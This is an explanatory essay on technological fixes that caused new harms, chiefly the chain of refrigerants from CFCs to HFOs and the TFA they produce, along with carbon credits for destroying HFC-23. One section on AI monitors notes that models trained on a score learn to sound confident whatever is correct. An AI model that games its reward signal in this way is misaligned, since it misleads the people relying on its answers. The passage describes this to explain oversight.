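# When remedial technologies created new harms, from CFC substitutes to pesticide resistance

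## What a technological fix is and how to judge one

A technological fix is a technology that removes or reduces a harm without changing the behaviour that produces it. A catalytic converter, for example, cleans a car's exhaust while the owner drives as much as before. Many fixes repair damage from an earlier technology, and some have caused new damage. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide in refrigerators, but scientists found decades later that they deplete the ozone layer. Historians of technology, sociologists and risk analysts (who estimate and compare dangers to health and the environment) have studied how this happens.

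*Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the phrase "technological fix" to Alvin Weinberg in 1965. Weinberg was a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear research, and he hoped that nuclear energy would end quarrels over scarce raw materials. He recalled wanting a name for "technical inventions that could help resolve predominantly social problems" (reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

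### Weinberg's case for fixes

Weinberg's argument in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) is mostly about how many people have to change their minds. He reasoned that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, so solving it means persuading many individuals to behave differently. People resist, particularly when the gain is distant and goes to everybody. Building a reactor or a desalination plant takes far fewer decisions, and engineers can tell fairly easily whether it is feasible. He pointed out, for example, that the pill fails unless a woman stays motivated every day, whereas an intra-uterine device needs one decision. He also cited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's view that safer cars will probably cut road deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving.

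The standard objection is that a fix leaves the cause of the problem in place. Weinberg himself raised this objection and accepted it. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with deterring large-scale war. He admitted that the resulting peace was fragile, partly because an aggressor still had a great advantage, and proposed to steady it with civil defence, a further fix. He concluded only that engineers can give reformers more options and more time.

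A fix can be worthwhile even if it leaves the cause in place. A seat belt does nothing about bad driving but still saves lives. If the behaviour continues, though, the fix has to keep working for just as long, and its side effects go on accumulating. The behaviour may also grow. *The low‐carbon risk society* (Sovacool, 2024), a review of the side effects of solar panels, electric cars and home energy retrofits, cites a finding that owners who thought of their electric cars as environmentally friendly drove them almost 65% more than older conventional cars. Some of that gap may come from who buys electric cars. Other critics, according to the same issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, treat reliance on technical solutions as a symptom of poor engineering, failed government policy or consumerism. Even if they are right, a particular fix could still have done far more good than harm.

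### Second-order harms and why people miss them

A fix's target harm is the harm it is meant to reduce. A second-order harm is a new harm that would not have occurred, or not at that scale, without the fix. Risk analysts usually write "target risk" and "countervailing risk", the terms John Graham and Jonathan Wiener used in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. Doctors have an older word, "iatrogenic", for injuries that medical care causes, and Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) applies it to government regulation.

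*Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) uses airbags as an example. By 1997, according to the US figures it cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Passenger airbags saved a net 132 lives, but they saved adults at the expense of children, and many people would object to that even at five lives saved for each one lost. Weakening the airbags would only have shifted deaths back towards adults. Wiener recounts that the solution was to require children to ride in the rear seat and to introduce airbags that adjust to the occupant. Graham and Wiener call a change that reduces both risks at once a "risk-superior move".

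The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic explanations of why people so often fail to foresee the second harm in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. One is ignorance, when the knowledge needed to foresee a consequence does not exist yet or would take too long to acquire before somebody has to act. Another is error, such as assuming that a method that worked before will work again in changed conditions. A third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so badly that they never consider what comes after it. Merton also listed moral values that crowd out any thought of consequences, and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. The cause matters because research can sometimes cure ignorance, but it does little about a manufacturer or a ministry with a strong reason not to look.

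Graham and Wiener added institutional reasons. A regulatory agency may have a single mission and narrow legal powers. Specialised bodies each focus on their own area, analysis costs money, and the people who will bear the side effect often have no voice in the decision. Wiener concluded twenty-five years after the book that the problem persists.

### Four kinds of trade-off

Graham and Wiener sorted side effects into four categories by asking whether the new harm is of the same kind as the target harm and whether it falls on the same people. The examples in this table are Sovacool's.

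| | The same people bear the new harm | Other people bear the new harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Offset*: a ban on cancer-causing fungicides lets fungi spread other cancer-causing compounds in food | *Transfer*: a factory cuts its toxic air emissions by producing hazardous waste, which exposes people near the landfill |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Substitution*: the fungicide ban raises food prices, and shoppers turn to cheap, salty food that is bad for the heart | *Transformation*: the factory closes, the neighbours breathe cleaner air and the workers lose their jobs |

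Sovacool sorted 75 examples from the research literature this way and counted 19 offsets, 25 substitutions, 14 transfers and 17 transformations. He chose the examples to illustrate a range, so the counts don't measure how common each kind is. His article swaps the definitions of substitution and transfer, but its examples use both terms in their usual sense.

The categories help with judging a fix because they show how far arithmetic can go. In an offset, an analyst can subtract the cancers caused from the cancers avoided. In a substitution, the analyst needs a common measure, such as years of life lost. In a transfer, the total harm may hardly change, but it now falls on people who gained nothing from the fix. Arithmetic alone can't settle whether cleaner air for the neighbours was worth the workers' jobs, because someone has to decide how much each group's loss should count.

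### Regrettable substitution

A common failure in chemical regulation is regrettable substitution, in which a manufacturer replaces a harmful substance with one that later proves harmful too. The Food Packaging Forum's *Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle* explains how this happens. Regulators assess chemicals one at a time. When they restrict one, the manufacturer wants a replacement that fits the existing product and machinery, and the easiest candidate is a close chemical relative about which toxicologists know little. Its similarity to the original makes it convenient to use, but also likely to act in a similar way in the body.

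Researchers have linked bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and can linings, to reduced semen quality and effects on the immune system. Companies have responded with "BPA-free" products, many of which contain bisphenol S or bisphenol F instead. Belgian adults took in more of these substitutes between 2015 and 2018, when the concentrations of five BPA alternatives in their urine rose, but their BPA levels did not change significantly. The evidence that the substitutes do harm is more limited. One group found that higher levels of bisphenol S in urine correlated with a higher risk of heart disease. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, a review, describes the substitutes as much less well studied than BPA, though possibly active on the same hormonal pathways. Given this limited evidence, Food Packaging Forum is right to call the case only a "possible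 example".

The usual proposal is to regulate chemicals by family. In *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, Chirsir, Palm and colleagues (2024) argue for doing this with substances that break down very slowly and travel easily through water. Of 13,405 identifiable chemicals on the European Union's register, 259 are thought to meet these criteria, but so much data is missing that the true number could be as high as 3,677. With gaps that large, regulators who assess one chemical at a time will always be behind the market. Regulating by family, however, may ban some harmless chemicals.

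A regrettable substitute can still be an improvement. If it does a tenth of the damage of the substance it replaced, the switch was good, and the only regret is that no better substitute was available or that nobody looked for one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes technological fixes harder to judge and correct. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates it as a tension between knowledge and control. People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know its effects, which show up only after wide use. By then, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

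Technological fixes are probably harder to test thoroughly and to withdraw than other technologies. The urgency of the target harm leaves less time for early testing. Later, anyone who proposes withdrawing the fix has to explain what will stop that harm from coming back.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct and moving in steps small enough to limit the damage from mistakes. Wiener similarly recommends that regulators keep collecting data after a rule takes effect and review the rule at set intervals, as some American programmes do every five or ten years. He acknowledges the burden of monitoring and the uncertainty for businesses that invested on the basis of the old rule. He also argues that learning from experience cannot protect against a catastrophe that would end civilisation, so he favours taking precautions against one in advance and assessing their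 side effects like any others.

### Five questions for every case

A verdict on any fix needs answers to the same five questions:

1. Did the target harm fall?
2. How did the new harm arise?
3. Who foresaw it, if anyone did?
4. What was the net effect?
5. What repaired the new harm, if anything has?

The question about foresight is included because people often call a harm "unforeseen" when someone did foresee it and was ignored. Wiener gives the example of Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr., who published a paper in 1843 on the contagiousness of childbed fever, an infection that doctors were giving to new mothers because they did not wash their hands. The profession was hostile to him until bacteriologists identified the microbe decades later. A case like that is no argument for more research before acting, because the knowledge already existed.

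Net effect is the hardest of the five to establish. It is the target harm avoided minus the second-order harm caused, compared with what would have happened without the fix:

$$\text{net effect} = (T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}) - (S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}})$$

Here *T* is the amount of target harm and *S* the amount of harm of the new kind, each with and without the fix. Nobody can observe the two "without" figures, so analysts must estimate them, and a careless estimate can reverse the answer. Wiener gives the example of workers injured while cleaning up hazardous waste. The clean-up's harm includes only the injuries beyond those the workers would have suffered in another job.

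Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that analysts of this school count the accidental harms of regulation but ignore its accidental benefits, which biases every result against regulating. Wiener replied that the 1995 book had asked for both, and gave the example of shutdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic, which brought cleaner air as well as isolation and depression. The objection is still a good one, because anyone who looks for fixes that backfired will find them. Wiener thought it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm. A full account of net effect therefore adds any side benefits to the harm avoided.

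### When the fix is an AI system

Developers of artificial intelligence now use AI systems to correct and oversee other AI systems. Most of these systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these by having the model predict an enormous quantity of existing text, then train it further by trial and error. The model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human raters, from an automatic check such as whether software runs correctly, or from another AI model that imitates human ratings or applies written rules. Training raises the score whether or not it measures the right thing, so if raters tend to prefer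 confident answers to correct ones, the model will learn to sound confident.

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another model's output or actions and flags problems for a person to review or software to block. Developers use AI for this partly because no company could hire enough people to read everything its models write. A model that operates a computer can also take dozens of steps while a person is still reading about one, and some work, such as a very long program or an intricate mathematical argument, is hard for people to grade at any speed. Monitoring is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, since the methods that produced the faulty behaviour stay in use and a second technology deals with the results. The *target harm* here includes false answers, dangerous instructions and sabotage. Second-order harms are also possible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that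 researchers who improve a model's score on a safety measure may make the model more capable in general, and so bring other dangers closer. It recommends that safety researchers report the gain in capability alongside the gain in safety.

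## Refrigerants: from CFCs to HFCs to HFOs

A refrigerator moves heat with a fluid called a refrigerant. The refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the cabinet, then a compressor raises its pressure so that it condenses outside and releases the heat. Air conditioners and heat pumps work the same way. Much of the refrigerant ends up in the atmosphere because pipes leak, mechanics spill some during repairs and people scrap old machines without emptying them, so its effects matter there as much as they do indoors.

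Since the 1920s, chemical companies have introduced four families of refrigerants that contain fluorine, each to fix a problem with its predecessors. CFCs replaced poisonous gases. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and then hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs, which destroy ozone. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) are now replacing HFCs, which warm the climate, but the most common HFO turns into an acid that hardly breaks down.

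### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three gases are toxic and some burn, so a leak in a kitchen could kill. CFCs, which are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, solved this problem because they do not burn, have low toxicity and do not break down when hot.

Manufacturers soon found other uses for CFCs. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) describes how half a dozen more followed, for cleaning solvents, foam and spray cans, until by the 1960s the American industry alone was worth $8 billion. Hair spray, deodorant and similar aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for only about 22% of CFC use in 1988. Most of the CFCs released therefore came from products that had nothing to do with replacing toxic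 refrigerants.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen is what made them dangerous higher up. Many gases last only a few weeks or years in the lower atmosphere, because the hydroxyl radical (OH), a reactive fragment that forms in sunlit air, pulls hydrogen atoms off them and they fall apart. A CFC molecule has no hydrogen. It survives until air currents carry it into the stratosphere, which begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then reacts with ozone in two steps:

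$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

A chlorine atom turns an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules and comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

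In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Few people reacted until the two presented it at a meeting of the American Chemical Society later that year and called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic sprays. Consumers began boycotts, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased CFCs out of spray cans. In 1975, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Research on both harms had been published by then, but new uses of CFCs and growth in existing ones offset the reductions from the spray-can bans.

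Scientists at the time expected noticeable ozone loss only around the middle of the twenty-first century. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. A ring of wind around the continent, the polar vortex, traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere, and chlorine reacts with the cloud particles in ways that speed up ozone destruction (NOAA, 2026). Nobody had predicted this in 1974, which makes it a good example of Merton's "ignorance". But ignorance doesn't explain why thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that 26 countries and the European Community signed in 1987 to limit ozone-depleting substances.

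### What earlier action could have achieved

Willi and colleagues tried to quantify the effect of those lost years. They modelled annual CFC production, how long each kind of product holds the gas before releasing it, and how long the gas then lasts in the air. A spray can releases its gas within a year or so, while insulating foam can hold it for decades. They then modelled a scenario in which substitution begins in 1975. CFC use in spray cans falls by 97% immediately, insulating foam uses half as much, and mechanics service equipment more carefully. From 1980, HCFC-22, which was already in production, replaces a fifth of the CFC-12 used in refrigeration.

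In the scenario, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine peak about 20% lower over the middle latitudes and about 30% lower over the poles. They return to their 1980 level about 20 years sooner in the middle latitudes, and a more speculative estimate is that the ozone hole would have recovered 25 years sooner. The gain for the climate is larger. The scenario avoids emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, about 16% of all the carbon dioxide that people emitted in those years.

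Molina and Rowland's warning came too late to prevent the ozone hole, because enough CFC to form it was already in the air or in products that would later release it.

This scenario relies heavily on hindsight. Several of the technologies it includes appeared only between 1988 and 1990, after the Montreal Protocol had given companies a reason to look for them. Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced their cleaning fluid for electronics, made from orchard and forest products, in January 1988. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced equipment for recycling car refrigerant a year later. Willi and colleagues argue that these technologies were feasible in the mid-1970s, which is plausible but hard to prove. However, they left out HFC-134a, which companies had developed and tested in the 1970s but did not sell until after the Protocol. Including it would have made the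 scenario's gains larger.

They also decline to blame the governments of the day. Scientists still disagreed about ozone loss, and nobody could estimate the cost of substitutes that did not exist yet. But in September 1976 Russell Peterson, who chaired President Ford's Council on Environmental Quality after 26 years as a DuPont chemist, called for immediate regulation and said that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty." The case for his view rests mostly on how long the gases last. If a gas lasts a century, regulators who wait for proof of harm will live with the harm for decades after they ban it.

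### HCFCs, HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The first substitutes kept the chlorine but added hydrogen. The hydrogen lets hydroxyl react with the molecule, so most of the substitute breaks down in the lower atmosphere and little of its chlorine reaches the ozone layer. HFCs contain no chlorine.

Two measures make the gases comparable. Ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone a kilogram of a gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential (GWP) is the warming a kilogram causes over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

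| Gas | Lifetime in the air | ODP | GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 1.0 | 5,160 |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | about 0.8 | 10,300 |
| HCFC-22 | 11.9 years | 0.03 | 1,780 |
| HCFC-141b | 9.4 years | 0.085 | 800 |
| HFC-134a | about 14 years | 0 | about 1,400 |
| HFO-1234yf | about 12 days | 0 | below 1 |

The CFC and HCFC figures come from Willi and colleagues, who took them from the 2018 international ozone assessment. The table gives a round figure for HFC-134a, the main refrigerant in cars until recently, because its GWP has ranged from 1,300 to 1,530 in successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

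HFCs warm the climate because their carbon-fluorine bonds absorb infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space, at wavelengths where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb little. A gas's GWP depends on how strongly it absorbs and how long it lasts in the atmosphere, and for refrigerants the lifetime usually matters more. Molecule for molecule, HCFC-22 absorbs about 60% as strongly as CFC-12, but its GWP is only about a sixth as high, mainly because it lasts 12 years instead of 102.

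By these measures every substitution was an improvement. A kilogram of HFC-134a does not damage the ozone layer and causes about a seventh of the warming of a kilogram of CFC-12. But total warming also depends on how much is used, and in 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15% a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the UN office that serves the treaty. Part of the growth came from replacing CFCs and HCFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The rest came from people buying more refrigerators and air conditioners, which no change of refrigerant could have prevented.

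Governments responded in October 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda, by adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol after seven years of negotiation. The Kigali Amendment was legally odd because the treaty exists to protect the ozone layer, which HFCs do not deplete. The negotiators relied on the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which covers changes in climate that affect ozone. They also had a practical reason to use the Protocol, since it limits what factories make and countries use, and a few factories are easier to control than millions of leaking machines.

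Under the amendment, rich countries must cut their production and consumption of HFCs by 85% from an agreed baseline by 2036. Most developing countries must cut theirs by 80% by 2045, and a second group, which starts later, by 85% by 2047. Without the amendment, HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, almost 8% of what the world emitted in 2025. The Ozone Secretariat projects that the cuts will prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The 2100 figure is much less certain, because it depends on how many air conditioners people would have bought over most of a century.

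World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, almost every country has met its first target, and 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. Emissions will fall more slowly than production because the gas already in machines will keep leaking for years. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy institute, estimates that the fluorinated gases entering the market by 2050 will be equivalent to 61 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and argues that preventing leaks and recovering used refrigerant could keep much of that out of the air.

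Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, as a by-product. The carbon credits they earned for destroying it are a separate case.

### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

Chemists designed HFOs to last days in the air instead of years. HFOs are olefins, molecules with a double bond between two carbon atoms, and hydroxyl reacts with that bond very quickly. HFO-1234yf, the refrigerant in most new cars, lasts about 12 days, so it has hardly any time to trap heat. But the fragment that carries most of its fluorine becomes trifluoroacetyl fluoride, which dissolves in cloud droplets and reacts with the water to form trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). The acid falls in rain within days.

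TFA is the smallest of the perfluorocarboxylic acids, which belong to the PFAS family, the "forever chemicals". It dissolves easily and resists almost every natural process that breaks chemicals down, so it builds up in soil, crops and surface water and is difficult to remove. Chirsir and colleagues want regulators to handle persistent, mobile substances like TFA by family.

HFC-134a also forms TFA, but less of it. In *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (2026), Hart, Hossaini and colleagues estimated that about 9% of HFC-134a molecules end up as TFA. Most of the others split between their two carbon atoms, and neither half can become TFA. For HFO-1234yf they assumed a yield of 100%, which is slightly high by their own chemistry, in which 94% of the trifluoroacetyl fluoride from other gases turned into TFA.

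The yields make it possible to work out how much TFA a leak produces. A molecule of HFC-134a weighs 102 atomic mass units, and a molecule of TFA weighs 114. HFO-1234yf also weighs 114. So one kilogram of each refrigerant gives

$$\text{HFC-134a:}\quad 1\ \text{kg} \times \frac{114}{102} \times 0.09 \approx 0.10\ \text{kg of TFA}$$

$$\text{HFO-1234yf:}\quad 1\ \text{kg} \times \frac{114}{114} \times 1.00 = 1.0\ \text{kg of TFA}$$

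At a 94% yield, the second figure is 0.94 kilograms. At either yield, the newer refrigerant produces nine or ten times as much TFA per kilogram leaked.

A kilogram of HFC-134a spreads around the globe and releases a tenth of a kilogram of trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) over decades. HFO-1234yf breaks down within weeks, so a larger share of its TFA falls on the regions where people drive.

Chemists had anticipated the TFA problem. Atmospheric scientists published global models of TFA from HCFCs and HFCs in 1995 and 1998, well before HFO-1234yf went into cars. Unlike the second-order harm of CFCs, that of HFOs was known in advance, but regulators were focused on warming and gave it little weight.

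### How much TFA there is

Hart and colleagues calculated how much TFA reached the ground from 2000 to 2022. They used a chemical transport model, a computer simulation that divides the atmosphere into boxes, moves gases between them according to recorded weather and calculates the reactions in each box. They entered monitoring stations' measured concentrations of three HCFCs, six HFCs and four inhaled anaesthetics, which also form TFA.

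Annual deposition of trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 tonnes in 2022. The uncertainty range for the 2022 figure is 18,600 to 25,000 tonnes, mostly because chemists disagree about how readily TFA and the compounds that form it dissolve in cloud water. Deposition over the whole period totalled 335,500 tonnes. As one refrigerant replaced another, the HCFC share of TFA from refrigerant gases fell from about 68% in 2000 to 19% in 2022, while the HFC-134a share rose from 28% to 69%. HCFCs and HFCs were therefore already producing substantial amounts of TFA before HFOs arrived.

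Ice provides an independent check on the model, because snow that fell decades ago still holds the TFA that came down with it. The Arctic is a good place to test the model because it has no local sources of TFA. At two ice caps in the Canadian Arctic, the model matches the record well, which suggests that CFC replacements are the main source of TFA there. On Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago, the model predicts more TFA than the ice contains. Hart and colleagues point out that the Svalbard ice cap melts more in summer, and meltwater may carry some of the TFA away. That explanation is reasonable, but the researchers who drilled the cores did not report their measurement errors, so it is impossible to say how closely the model matches the ice.

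Further south, TFA concentrations in the model's rain are about equal to the lowest measurements and far below the highest, so industrial regions must have another source of the acid. To test whether this source was HFO-1234yf, Hart and colleagues added estimates of its leaks from cars to the model. Modelled global TFA production in 2020 rose by 31% with a low estimate of the leaks and by 187% with a high one. With the high estimate, the model matched winter measurements of rain that other researchers had collected at eight sites in Germany in 2018 and 2019, but it still gave too little TFA in spring and summer. The very wide range reflects how uncertain the estimates of leaks from cars are.

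A second group, led from the University of Bristol, modelled the emissions and breakdown of both car refrigerants in Europe. HFO-1234yf may already be a significant source of TFA across Europe, and possibly the dominant one, according to the university's announcement, which Environmental News Network carried in July 2026 as *Replacement ‘Climate-Friendly’ Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising Forever Chemical Pollution in Europe*. This fits Hart and colleagues' findings in German rain, though both groups used models that depend on uncertain estimates of leaks.

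Future TFA is the larger worry. The 2022 international ozone assessment projects that HFO-1234yf will produce 340,000 to 490,000 tonnes of TFA a year by 2050 if manufacturers keep replacing HFC-134a with it. One year at the lower figure would match all the TFA deposited from HCFCs, HFCs and anaesthetics between 2000 and 2022.

### Whether the TFA matters

Defenders of HFOs can argue that nobody has shown TFA to be harmful at the levels people now encounter, and Hart and colleagues agree that current environmental levels are below known safe thresholds. They add that those thresholds rest on limited data, because toxicologists have studied TFA much less than larger related chemicals. One published estimate of the concentration at which effects on wildlife might begin is 0.12 micrograms per litre, and the German health target for drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre. The highest monthly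 value for rain in Hart and colleagues' model was 39 micrograms per litre, in Central Africa in 2022. Concentrations in drinking water can differ from those in rain, because rivers and lakes dilute rain, while evaporation and repeated rainfall can concentrate TFA again.

TFA also comes from some pesticides, which turn into it in the soil, and from landfills and factories, from which it reaches water. More than five million known compounds contain the chemical group that can produce it. A ban on HFO-1234yf would therefore slow the build-up without ending it, and in farming areas the benefit might be small.

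I don't think either reply settles the matter for a chemical as persistent as TFA. Regulators can wait until a short-lived pollutant approaches a dangerous level, then cut emissions, and the level will fall. The level of TFA reflects everything released so far, so a comfortable margin today is a poor guide to the margin in 2050.

Other feared side effects have turned out to be minor. Some fluorinated gases can break down into HFC-23, which would have offset part of the climate gain from HFOs. EFCTC, which represents fluorocarbon makers, reports that the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel now estimates that this source produces less than 215 tonnes a year, half its earlier figure.

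### Rules, and ways to cool with less refrigerant

Rules in Europe and the United States strictly regulate refrigerants for their warming effect but hardly address TFA. Since 2017 the EU has banned refrigerants with a GWP above 150 in new cars, which is why carmakers moved to HFO-1234yf. A 2024 EU regulation phases out HFC sales by 2050. In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 requires an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036. HFOs remain legal under all three laws.

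Europe has moved further towards treating TFA as a hazard. The EU's chemicals agency lists it as harmful to aquatic life with long-lasting effects, and a proposal before the agency would also classify it as toxic to reproduction. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a group, using a definition that covers both HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf. The EPA issued a PFAS reporting rule the same year with a narrower definition that covers HFC-134a but not HFO-1234yf or TFA. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that delegates at the Montreal Protocol's November 2025 meeting heard that nearly a third of the gases the treaty controls can be classed as PFAS.

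If regulators restrict HFOs, manufacturers could return to simpler fluids such as propane and carbon dioxide. Both have very low GWPs and form no TFA, but propane is flammable and carbon dioxide needs heavy, high-pressure equipment. Large cold stores still use ammonia, because trained staff can manage a poisonous gas in a plant room far more easily than a family can in a kitchen. That suggests the original harm depended partly on where people installed the equipment.

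Engineers can also reduce the need for a refrigerant. The Ozone Secretariat recommends combining the change of refrigerant with more efficient machines, fans, evaporative coolers, and buildings and cities designed to stay cooler. It has concluded that substitution can't be the only approach while demand for air conditioning grows so fast. Similar approaches worked well for CFCs and created no new persistent gas. Companies replaced most of the CFC in spray cans with products that contained no fluorocarbons, and in 1990 Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, gave away its patented method of cleaning electronics with water.

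Even so, nearly every country changed refrigerants first, for the reason Weinberg gave. A few chemical companies and carmakers can agree on a new refrigerant, but shading, insulation and street trees depend on millions of builders, landlords and city councils, many of them in countries where people need cooling now to survive heatwaves.

### The net effect so far

The ozone layer is recovering, although the size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to that recovery. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine as in 2000. WMO reports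 the 2022 assessment's projection that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Part of the delay in the ozone layer's recovery is avoidable. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the recovery.

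The EPA has estimated that the Montreal Protocol will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer, about 1.6 million deaths from skin cancer and more than 45 million cases of cataracts in the United States alone. Phasing out CFCs also avoided five times as much greenhouse gas as fully carrying out the first stage of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have. Compared with uncontrolled growth in CFCs, the chain of substitutes has done far more good than harm, even counting the warming from HFCs.

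The switch from HFCs to HFOs is harder to judge. When a kilogram of HFO-1234yf leaks in place of a kilogram of HFC-134a, it avoids warming equivalent to about 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide but adds roughly 0.9 kilograms of trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). The two effects have no common unit, because scientists understand the effects of carbon dioxide reasonably well but know very little about the effects of drinking water containing TFA over a lifetime. On present evidence the switch looks worthwhile, at least as a stopgap. However, chlorine leaves the stratosphere over several decades once factories stop making CFCs, and HFC-134a leaves the air in about 14 years, whereas TFA would remain. If toxicologists later find that TFA is harmful at the levels then in rivers and crops, a ban on HFOs would stop the increase but would not remove the TFA already there.

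## Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Companies use HCFC-22 both as a refrigerant and as a raw material for fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes non-stick coatings. They make it by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, so that fluorine replaces two of chloroform's three chlorine atoms. Some molecules react once more and lose the last chlorine too:

$$\text{CHCl}_3 + 2\,\text{HF} \rightarrow \text{CHClF}_2 + 2\,\text{HCl}$$

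$$\text{CHClF}_2 + \text{HF} \rightarrow \text{CHF}_3 + \text{HCl}$$

The unwanted product, CHF₃, is HFC-23. It has an atmospheric lifetime of 228 years and a GWP of 14,700, the highest of any HFC (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024, *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*). Demand for it is low, so plants vent it unless somebody pays or orders them not to. Operators can make less of it by adjusting the process, but only an incinerator gets rid of nearly all of it.

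The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) paid plants in developing countries to incinerate HFC-23. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it kept out of the air, and a company or government with an emissions limit in a rich country could buy that credit and emit one more tonne itself. This trade leaves the climate no worse off only if the gas would otherwise have reached the air. By 2015, 19 HFC-23 projects had received 540 million credits, about a third of all the CDM had issued.

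### What the waste was worth

Kyoto's rules valued a tonne of HFC-23 at 11,700 credits, from a GWP estimate of the late 1990s. To turn that into income per tonne of refrigerant, one needs the by-product rate, the weight of HFC-23 a plant makes per unit weight of HCFC-22. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the crediting rules, puts the average at 3.21% for 18 plants between 2000 and 2004. At a round 3%:

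$$1\ \text{t HCFC-22} \rightarrow 0.03\ \text{t HFC-23} \times 11{,}700 = 351\ \text{credits}$$

Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. However, EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, counted almost 129 million HFC-23 credits in purchases that involved the World Bank, worth €775 million, or about €6 each. China, where most of the plants were, also took 65% of the revenue in tax.

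| Credit price | Credit income per tonne of HCFC-22 | After China's tax |
|---|---|---|
| €24 | €8,424 | €2,948 |
| €6 | €2,106 | €737 |

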